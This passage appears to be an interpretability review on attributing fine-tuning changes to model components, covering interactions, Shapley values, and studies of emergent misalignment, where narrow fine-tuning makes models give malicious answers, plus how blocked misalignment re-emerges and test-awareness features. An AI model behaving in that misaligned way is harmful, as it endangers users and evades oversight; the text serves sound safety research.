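Llama's shares also suggest this. Its four groups contribute about equally when measured along the toxic direction, but their shares increase from 3 to 44 percent in the order they were added. Either the last group matters more for reasons the toxic direction doesn't capture, or a group has more effect once the others are in place. Yang and colleagues report only one order, so their results can't show which is true.

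This high coverage also has drawbacks. The four groups contain 57,501 of GPT-2's 98,304 feed-forward neurons, each chosen because it moved in the direction that reduces toxicity. The patch also made the model's text worse. F1, which here measures how much of a real Wikipedia sentence's continuation the model reproduces, fell from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2, whereas it was 0.195 after DPO. The patch also lowered F1 in the other three models.

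Intervening on this many neurons can produce as large a shift as training did without reproducing the changes training made. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 percent of each original model's neurons by 1 percent, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity, without using the DPO model's activations. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, compared with 0.210 and 0.241 under DPO. But the changes in activation under DPO were almost uncorrelated with how similar a neuron's direction was to w.

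### Redundancy and synergy

The simplest case in which effects depend on each other has two components, A and B, that together make up the whole change. Let Y₀₀ be the behaviour when both have their old values, Y₁₀ when only A has its new value, Y₀₁ when only B does, and Y₁₁ when both do. Define

a = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

b = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

i = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The total shift is then

T = Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = a + b + i

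The last term, i, is the interaction. If i is positive, part of the shift appears only when both components are new, which is called synergy. If i is negative, each component can produce some of the same shift, which is called redundancy.

Coverage by adding A is a/T. Coverage by removing A is (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)/T, which equals (a + i)/T. Summing over both components gives

sum by adding = 1 − i/T

sum by removing = 1 + i/T

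The two sums miss 100 percent by the same amount in opposite directions. Here are two versions of the earlier example, in which training raises a model's refusal rate from 20 to 70 percent:

| | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with only A new | 60% | 25% |
| Refusal rate with only B new | 60% | 25% |
| Interaction | −30 points | +40 points |
| Coverage by adding | 80% + 80% = 160% | 10% + 10% = 20% |
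| Coverage by removing | 20% + 20% = 40% | 90% + 90% = 180% |
| Adding A and then B | 80% + 20% = 100% | 10% + 90% = 100% |

Yang and colleagues added components one at a time, which makes the shares sum to the coverage of the whole set. But the interaction is then counted in the share of whichever component comes last. In the redundant case, B's share is 20 percent if it is added second and 80 percent if it is added first, so it depends on the order the analyst chose. The coverage of the whole set is the same in any order.

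Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the two cases as logic gates. Either input is enough in an OR gate, and both are necessary in an AND gate. They also describe a third kind, the ADDER gate, whose inputs have independent effects. Removing inputs one at a time can miss an OR gate completely, as happens with backup heads, and adding them one at a time can miss an AND gate. When they applied both methods to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

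Interactions can also be too small to notice individually. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three small models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about only the first step often changed the answer, in this example from Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it.

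On average, a subset's effect was only about 80 percent of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Yet only about 1 percent of pairs had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, which was at least 5 percent of the full effect. Both can be true because many small interactions can produce a large shortfall. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so an average shortfall of 0.3 percent of the sum per pair is enough to leave the full set 20 percent short. Finding no large interaction within any pair therefore doesn't show that the shares will add up.

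An explanation can also be wrong when the shares do add up. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, and the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly. But replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any such question, and apparently carried no information about the particular country.

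### Interactions between two versions of a model

Yavuz compared runs of one model on different questions. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured interactions between two versions of a model, using five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Component A was the early layers' output, and component B was the late layers, about the last 40 percent of the model. At the first point where the two versions would choose different tokens, Zhou measured the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token.

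Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised this difference by 0.759 when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.439 when they came from the tuned model. The interaction is the gap between these two effects, 1.680. The tuned late layers therefore multiply the odds of the tuned model's token by about 2 in the first case and 11 in the second. A study that tested the late layers only inside the tuned model would attribute the whole effect to them, though much of it depends on the tuned early layers.

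Other kinds of training produced almost no interaction. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths, raised the preference for OpenMath2's tokens on maths prompts by 3.430 when combined with the base model's early layers and by 3.275 with their own. The interaction can differ even between two models that learn the same answers. Zhou trained one copy of a model to follow ordinary requests for a format such as JSON, and another to give the same answers in response to made-up codes. The interaction was larger with the codes in all six pairs of training runs, by an average of 5.56 logits for one base model and 4.18 for another. So we can't tell from a change in behaviour whether the effects of its components will add up.

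Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged activations in both directions and found both patterns from the refusal example. Further training had made several models better at judging whether negated statements about geography were true. In OLMo 2, copying the new activations at the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 reproduced 82 percent of the improvement, while restoring the old ones in the trained model removed 62 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the new activations reproduced at most 19 percent at any layer, but restoring the old ones at layer 11 removed almost all of the improvement. The trained Gemma model thus depends on its new reading of the statement, but that reading is of little use to the base model without the other changes. (The Gemma result is less certain, because its base model rarely answered with either of the two words it was supposed to choose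 between.)

One set of activations can account for more than 100 percent of a change by itself. In another of Laubrock's experiments, training lowered the Apertus model's score for distinguishing between AI-written and human text from 0.43 to −0.04, where 0 means chance. Copying only the new layer 12 activations that come after the text lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.48, a drop equal to 194 percent of the one caused by training. Laubrock points out that small disturbances can change the result a lot when a model's judgements are close to chance.

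### When the measurement creates the interaction

Sometimes an interaction comes from the scale used to measure the change. Suppose two components each add the same amount to the log-odds of a refusal, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the refusal rate, regardless of the other. If together they raise the refusal rate from 1 to 50 percent, each alone raises it to about 9 percent. Coverage by adding is then 17 percent for each, so they look synergistic. If together they raise it from 50 to 99 percent, each alone raises it to about 91 percent. Coverage by adding is then 83 percent for each, so they look redundant.

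The KL divergence has a similar effect, because it grows roughly with the square of a small difference. Correcting half of the difference therefore closes three quarters of the gap, and correcting only the other half does the same. This is one way that a crosscoder's features and its error can each close 60 percent of the gap between two models, even though together they make up the whole difference in activations.

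Patching can also count the same effect twice. Suppose training changes only the weights of component A, and A influences the output only through B. Copying A's new value into the earlier model causes B to compute its new value too, so A's coverage is 100 percent. Copying B's new value also gives 100 percent, so the sum is 200 percent. Removing the change in either component from the later model also gives 100 percent each, so that sum is 200 percent too. A simple interaction between two components can't produce this pattern, because it would put one sum above 100 percent and the other below.

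Holding B at its old value while patching A removes the double counting, but A then gets 0 percent and B gets 100, although training changed only A's weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise argues that, in patching between a base model and a specialised one, a component's new activation can restore the behaviour even if the change isn't in that component's own weights.

### Direct and indirect effects

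Statisticians have studied the same problem in causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this method to neurons and attention heads. When the effect in question is a change in a model, the treatment is the further training and the mediator is the named component. Let A be that component and B the rest of the model. The terms then correspond as follows:

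- a is the pure indirect effect, which passes through the component alone
- b is the pure direct effect, which bypasses the component
- i is the mediated interaction
- a + i is the total indirect effect

Coverage by adding measures the pure indirect effect (a) as a share of T, and coverage by removing measures the total indirect effect (a + i) as a share of T. Some studies report a direct and an indirect effect that do sum to the total. For example, *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses the total indirect effect and the pure direct effect (b), so that (a + i) + b = T. This assigns the entire interaction (i) to the component. One could just as well use a and b + i, which assigns the interaction to the rest of the model.

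*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect can depend heavily on whether it is added or removed. The paper studies the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, comparing normal prompts with prompts containing three unrelated names. For one name mover, adding its normal value to a run on an altered prompt changed the logit difference by 2.575, the pure indirect effect. Removing that value from a normal run changed the logit difference by only 0.294. The gap comes from an interaction of −2.281.

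The heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite pattern. Adding any one of them to a run on an altered prompt does almost nothing, because the heads that use its information aren't in their normal state. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by the effect of adding each one, eight of the nine that detect the repeated name fell outside the top 26 (the published circuit has 26 heads). When they ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one, all nine were in the top 26, but four heads that resemble the name movers dropped from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

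Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The circuit therefore accounts for 129 percent of the total effect and the other heads for 39 percent, and an interaction of −68 percent brings the sum to 100. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

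Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derived what determines the size of the interaction. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream,

i = δ_Aᵀ H δ_B

where δ_A and δ_B are the changes that A and B make to the residual stream, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives, which measures how curved the function is. If both changes become ten times smaller, a and b become roughly ten times smaller but i becomes about a hundred times smaller. Light fine-tuning should therefore produce shares that nearly add up, provided that the measure of behaviour is smooth.

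The toxicity case shows why the size of individual changes isn't enough to judge their combined effect. DPO changed the average neuron's activation in Llama by less than 1 percent, but it changed hundreds of thousands of neurons together. Toxicity also doesn't change smoothly here, because the model writes the most probable token at each step, and a tiny change can replace one token with another.

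### Shapley values

One way to make the shares add up is to average over every possible order of adding the components. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of cooperation. For a component j among n components,

φⱼ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other components, s is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the shift that S produces when only its members have their new values. With two components,

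φ_A = a + i/2

φ_B = b + i/2

Each gets half of the interaction, so φ_A is exactly halfway between the effect of adding A and the effect of removing it.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) used Shapley values to explain changes in a model's performance between two sets of data. It proves that the shares sum to the total change and that a factor that didn't change gets nothing. It also proves that swapping "before" and "after" only reverses the signs, so adding and removing factors give shares of the same size. According to *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), any method that satisfies a short list of such conditions must give the same shares as Shapley values. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied the method to attention heads, averaging how much performance improves when each head is switched on.

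The refusal example supports the objection that Shapley values hide the interaction between components without explaining it. A and B each get a 50 percent share in both the redundant and synergistic cases, but restoring A's old value lowers the refusal rate by 10 points in the redundant case and 45 points in the synergistic case. A developer who used the Shapley value to predict the drop would expect 25 points in both cases.

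A component's Shapley value also depends on how the analyst divides up the other components. Suppose that either A or B is enough to produce the whole shift, so each gets 50 percent. If the analyst splits B into two parts that are both needed for it to work, A's share rises to 67 percent, because A produces the shift whenever it is added before at least one of those parts, which happens in two thirds of the possible orders. If each part of B is instead enough on its own, A's share falls to 33 percent. A itself is the same in every case. A feature dictionary can represent the same content with one feature or several, so the size of the dictionary could affect the Shapley values even of features that were not split.

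Another difficulty is that the method requires a rule for switching a component off. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how different rules lead to different shares, even though each rule gives only one set of shares. This is less of a problem when explaining a change, since "off" naturally means the component's old value.

Even when shares sum to 100 percent, individual shares can be negative or exceed 100 percent. In GPT-2's toxicity case, if patching all the feed-forward neurons reproduced the entire effect of DPO, the neurons that reduce toxicity would have a Shapley value of 157 percent and the opposing neurons one of −57 percent. These figures are more informative than the original 121 percent because they include the opposing neurons. But each also includes half of an interaction equal to 71 percent of the shift, which readers couldn't detect from the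 two shares alone.

Shapley values are still a reasonable way to divide credit when someone needs one number per component. They treat interchangeable components equally and don't depend on an arbitrary order. The objection applies mainly to reporting them alone. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) also measures interactions to learn how a model processes its input.

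Another option is to list the interaction as a separate item. The redundant case then becomes 80 + 80 − 60 = 100 percent and the synergistic case 10 + 10 + 80 = 100 percent, which makes the difference clear. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, recommend a similar approach in medicine. They argue that the mediated interaction, which researchers often regard as a nuisance, can provide important clinical information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of language models, since the sign and size of the interaction helped them distinguish heads with different functions.

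The main obstacle to calculating exact Shapley values is the number of sets to test. With n components there are 2ⁿ sets, which is 4,096 for Yavuz's 12 neurons and far too many for the thousands of features in a dictionary. Analysts can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, or put the components into a few groups and test every combination of groups. Yang and colleagues used four neuron groups, which have 16 combinations including the original model with nothing patched, and reported results for five. Eleven more patching runs per model would have been enough to calculate every group's share and every interaction among the groups.

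## If removing a component removes a new behaviour, has the behaviour been explained?

Coverage and Shapley values both use the values that training gave a component. In many of the best-known studies of changed models, researchers instead increase or decrease a component as far as they can without making the text incoherent, and measure how much the behaviour changes. This shows how well the component controls the behaviour. Control can be almost complete even when coverage is low, so the two need separate evidence.

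### Three claims and a test for each

Saying that a component explains a new behaviour can mean that it is enough to produce the behaviour, that the behaviour depends on it, or that it is what training changed. Researchers have tested all three claims on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on a wider set of 48. Misalignment rates from studies that used different questions are therefore hard to compare.

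Several teams have found a direction in the activations associated with misaligned answers, typically by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested such a direction in the Qwen2.5 models.

To test whether the direction was enough to cause misaligned answers, the researchers took it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. To test whether the behaviour depended on the direction, they removed it from a model that they had fine-tuned on openly harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 21 to 10 percent, so about half of the behaviour remained.

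To find out whether training had changed it, they compared the direction with how the activations moved during fine-tuning on insecure code. Under low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the weights, the cosine similarity between the two reached +0.17. Under full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, it was −0.10. This fits the behaviour, since 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. But the third claim still has the weakest support. A cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3 percent (0.17²) of the squared length of the movement lay along the direction, and on a second set of prompts the movement pointed away from the direction under both methods, though less so under LoRA.

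### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in SAE features. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Their SAE for the middle layer had 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's activity rose after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts, then steered the model with each of 1,000 candidates. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less.

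The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity rose in every misaligned version, by enough to separate them perfectly from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and lowered the rates in misaligned models nearly to their original levels.

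These results partly support all three claims, but they don't give a coverage figure, because Wang and colleagues chose the steering strengths themselves. They also found that no single feature reproduces the whole change. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though a sarcasm feature could produce those. None of the fine-tuned models had the same mix of behaviours as any one feature. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity rose, which would miss these.

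A behaviour can also disappear while some effects of the training that caused it remain. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1 percent when the examples were secure code and to 0.5 percent when they were correct health advice. But at the end of the retraining, the version given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the version given secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour and leaves more of what the model learned from the insecure code in place.

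### Is there one misalignment direction?

If every kind of bad training used the same direction, a single component could explain many different changes. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is close to true. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the team took a direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, added it to the original model, and removed it from that fine-tuned version and two others. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8.

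*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between directions depends on the format of the training examples. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Rewriting the same medical content as code also changed the direction, with a similarity of 0.46 between the two versions in a Qwen model.

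They then removed directions from the Olmo model that they had trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced the share of misaligned answers by 71 percent, from 4.48 to 1.30 percent. Removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent. The insecure-code direction hardly overlaps with the model's own, yet removing it had a larger effect on the behaviour. The comparison doesn't include a random direction, so the increase may not be specific to insecure code. Either way, removing a direction can strongly affect a behaviour even if training apparently made little use of that direction.

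Different models may still share some of the mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identified three attention heads in the same positions across fine-tuned models, and found that one model's activations at these heads could partly substitute for another's.

### Blocking features during training

The largest reductions come from intervening while the model is still learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted the model to learn to give this advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. They first fine-tuned it normally, then selected 20 SAE features at layer 20 of 32 in much the same way as OpenAI had. Unlike the OpenAI team, they also considered features whose activity had fallen. They then started again from the original model and added a penalty:

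total loss = training loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, sₖ(zₖ − zₖ⁰))²

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same text. The sign sₖ is +1 if the feature rises with misalignment and −1 if it falls. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The misalignment test used 29 prompts that had not been used to choose the features. Two judge models rated the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, and ratings of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Normal fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 0 to 40 percent. The rate was 21 percent with λ = 1,000 and 2.8 percent with λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 allowed a similar reduction, from 38 to 3 percent, with almost no increase in incoherence.

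The same 20 features also worked for other training subjects, including vulnerable code and bad health, legal and career advice. Averaged over six subjects, a λ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the bad advice they had learned fell by 4 percent. The largest reduction with these features was about 95 percent. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. Penalising the 20 features whose activity had changed most had only a partial effect, so the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that best control the behaviour.

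The effect didn't last under longer training. After two passes through the financial examples with λ = 3,000, about 32 percent of answers were misaligned, even though the penalty stayed near zero the whole time. The model had learned to be misaligned without moving the 20 features in the harmful direction on the training text. (The penalty covered only that text, so the features might still have moved on the test prompts.)

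Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for how misalignment returned. It came back even with the later layers frozen, so those layers didn't have to change. Replacing the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token reduced misalignment to zero, so the cause was already present at that layer. A new search at layer 20 found 20 features with about 0.6 times the average steering effect of the first 20. Blocking a larger set, which included features from this search, kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training, but misalignment still rose over time. The first 20 features were one route to misalignment, and the model developed others in the same layer.

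### Why a 95 percent reduction is not 95 percent coverage

Coverage by removing is measured by swapping values within one finished model, whereas BLOCK-EM compares two separate training runs. Its penalty changes how all the weights develop, so the two models differ in far more than 20 features. Penalizing KL divergence from the original model also reduces misalignment, though less efficiently, and does so without identifying any component. A large reduction therefore doesn't by itself show that the behaviour has been explained.

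Another reason is that a component may be a bottleneck. Suppose fine-tuning changes a hundred components in the early layers, all of which affect the output only through one feature. Blocking that feature stops the effects of all hundred. Even if the feature's coverage were 100 percent, the explanation would show only where the change passes through, and not which components activate the feature or on which prompts.

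Nadaf got very different results from one set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, depending on the intervention. Nadaf found the directions before any fine-tuning, by comparing the model's activations on identical answers when the instructions described the speaker as reckless and when they described the speaker as careful. Without intervention, fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 percent of answers misaligned.

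| Intervention on the same directions | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing them throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned, a reduction of 100% |
| Removing them from the finished model | a reduction of 36% (95% interval 17–52%) |
| Adding them to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% misaligned, or 164% of what fine-tuning produced |

Random directions had almost no effect in any of these tests. None of the three figures measures coverage, since Nadaf either set the directions to zero or chose their strength. The 100 percent figure may also have arisen because removing the directions stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, which would have prevented it from spreading. The model's success at giving that advice fell from 90 percent to zero, though Nadaf cautions that the two results are not independent, because both come from the same score for how aligned an answer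 is. BLOCK-EM is more informative here because its models still learned the bad advice.

Strong steering can also change a behaviour through a component that training barely altered. Suppose that the log-odds of a harmful answer are

f + g − 4

where f and g are the strengths of two features. Both are 0 in the original model, so 1.8 percent of its answers are harmful. Training raises f to 1 and g to 3, which makes 50 percent harmful. An analyst who steers f down to −3 in the later model brings the rate back to 1.8 percent, and steering f up to 4 in the original model produces the full 50 percent. By both tests, f has complete control.

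The coverage of f is much lower. Restoring f to 0 in the later model reduces the rate only to 27 percent, so coverage by removing is 48 percent. Setting f to its new value of 1 in the original model raises the rate only to 4.7 percent, so coverage by adding is 6 percent. If training had instead left f at 0 and raised g to 4, both coverage figures for f would be zero, but subtracting 4 from f would still suppress the behaviour completely.

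The same data could often provide both measures. Both the OpenAI team and Ustaomeroglu and Qu had the two versions of each model and the features' values in each, so they could have exchanged those values on the same text instead of choosing a strength. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did exchange all of layer 20, and coverage by removing was 100 percent for the misalignment that had returned. But as with Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical model, exchanging a whole layer explains very little.

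### Rebuilding a reasoning model from steering directions

Venhoff and colleagues steered base models to try to produce a new ability instead of removing one. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and each reasoning model this closed on each test. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other two tests contain harder competition problems.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH | Tokens steered |
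|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.3–7.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9–8.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9–6.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 11.5–12.2% |
| **Imitation of a stronger model** | | | | |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12.0–15.8% |
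| R1-Distill 8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5–17.6% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9–15.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.3–23.7% |
| **Both** | | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.0–28.6% |

The average of 76 percent for reinforcement learning combines better results for small models with worse results for large ones. On the two harder tests, steering closed 93 percent of the gap on average for the two smaller models but only 52 percent for the two larger ones. In the largest pair, steering raised the 32B model's accuracy on Hendrycks-MATH from 65.7 to 80.6 percent, while the reasoning model scored 95.9, so about half of the improvement is still unexplained.

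The hybrid also relies on the reasoning model throughout. It writes a token without steering only if both models would choose that token. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step to steer towards, and a small network sets the strength. The reasoning model also influenced the steering directions and strengths, because Venhoff and colleagues trained both to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. The base model's remaining role is to carry out each step.

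To see which parts of the procedure matter, they altered it for the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, where the full version closed about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the procedure closed only 20 to 28 percent. Steering at random positions widened the gap by 8 percent for the smaller model and closed 28 percent of it for the larger. The result therefore depends heavily on both the timing and the choice of step, and both come from the reasoning model.

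Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't pass on the answers. They are probably right, since a direction for "performing calculations" doesn't specify a number, but the small share of steered tokens doesn't prove it. A choice among 15 kinds of step carries up to 3.9 bits, so 60 steered tokens in a 500-token solution could carry over 230 bits, while a three-digit answer requires only about 10.

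Part of the gap may come from the prompts rather than from training. The reasoning models received the question and an instruction to reason step by step, which may have helped them, while the base model and the hybrid received only the question.

The experiment supports the claim that the directions, with the reasoning model's guidance, are enough to produce much of the improvement. It doesn't test whether the reasoning model depends on the same directions or whether training changed them. Venhoff and colleagues think the figures for imitation are low because imitation taught new ways of reasoning, but they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable directions.

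### When a reliable lever is enough

A developer who wants to stop a known behaviour may not need to know how much of it a feature explains. An intervention that works on new prompts and does little harm elsewhere is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe their aim as practical, and they chose the right tests for it. The tests cover new prompts, other training subjects and two further models, and include checks for incoherence and lost abilities. A low coverage figure would not weaken these results.

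A feature can also be a warning sign before any shift occurs. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5 percent of the training examples were incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Coverage is undefined in that case because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

This defence depends on the intervention working reliably, and the evidence for that covers only the conditions tested so far. BLOCK-EM's features lost much of their effect with a second pass through the data. Removing a direction that came from one kind of training made another model more misaligned. Timing also matters, because removing the misalignment direction from a finished model helps, but steering away from it during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this to a 7B model during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice,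 misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 percent. In the 32B model, they rose from about 19 to 28 percent, while random directions caused no increase in either. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating when the direction is pushed below its normal level.

In an audit, an intervention can therefore show that a component affects a known behaviour, how far the developer can reduce that behaviour in a particular model, and what side effects this has. It can't show what share of the shift the component accounts for, what else training changed, or whether the behaviour could return through a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues also note that their case was an easy one to audit. They already knew what the behaviour was, had prompts that elicited it and a grader that could recognise it, and were comparing models before and after a brief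 fine-tuning. The same limits apply when developers inhibit features linked to a model's awareness that it is being tested. They learn how the model behaves with those features weakened, but not whether it has another way to recognise a test.

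## Do the descriptions of components capture what the components do?

Coverage measures only how much of a shift the components account for. Like a circuit's faithfulness, it doesn't depend on whether anyone has described the components correctly. The share of the shift that people can describe is a separate figure, normally a smaller one.

Suppose again that training raises a refusal rate from 20 to 70 percent, and that copying the new values of a dozen features into the old model raises its rate to 50 percent. The features carry 30 of the 50 points, or 60 percent of the shift. Now suppose another language model is given the descriptions and the prompts, but not the real values, and predicts how active each feature is in the later model. If putting these predictions into the old model raises its refusal rate to 35 percent, the descriptions have reproduced 15 points, which is half of what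 the features carried and 30 percent of the whole shift. The features carry another 30 percent that the descriptions miss because they don't fully capture when the features are active. The remaining 40 percent is the residual.

### How researchers score descriptions

A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models write most of the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages on which a feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and asked what they had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. Checking the descriptions costs far more, and there are three common ways to do it:

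- In simulation, a second model reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.
- In detection, the second model judges which of a set of passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

With Llama as the second model, scoring 100,000 features costs about $3,600 by simulation and $600 to $700 by fuzzing or detection. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so descriptions that scored higher by any of the three methods also tended to get higher ratings from people.

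Descriptions written from the passages where a feature is most active are specific, but they often fail on passages where the feature is only weakly active. Scoring the descriptions only on the most active passages won't reveal this failure.

Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features in Pythia-160M while changing details of the procedure. Average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four kinds of text, where 0.5 is chance. But when only the random sample of passages changed, stable differences between features accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in detection scores and none of the variation in simulation scores. The ten best-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. An analyst explaining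 a change in a model with a dozen features needs those features' individual scores, which can be unreliable even when the average is steady.

### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

A stricter test is to replace part of the model's computation with predictions based on the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They first replaced the layer with a transcoder of 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Then they gave Llama 3 8B each feature's description with each of 10,000 passages and had it predict how active the feature should be on the passage's last token. They rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often and as strongly as it really is, kept the 32 highest for each passage, and used the transcoder to compute the layer's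 output from those.

With the transcoder's real activations, Pythia predicted text only as well as a version trained on 25 percent of the data. With activations predicted from the descriptions, this fell to between 10 and 15 percent, about the same as with the layer's output replaced by zeros. On a scale where zeros score 0 and the real activations score 100, the descriptions scored close to 0. A similar test with an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. Without the rescaling, Pythia did about as badly as a model that had barely been trained.

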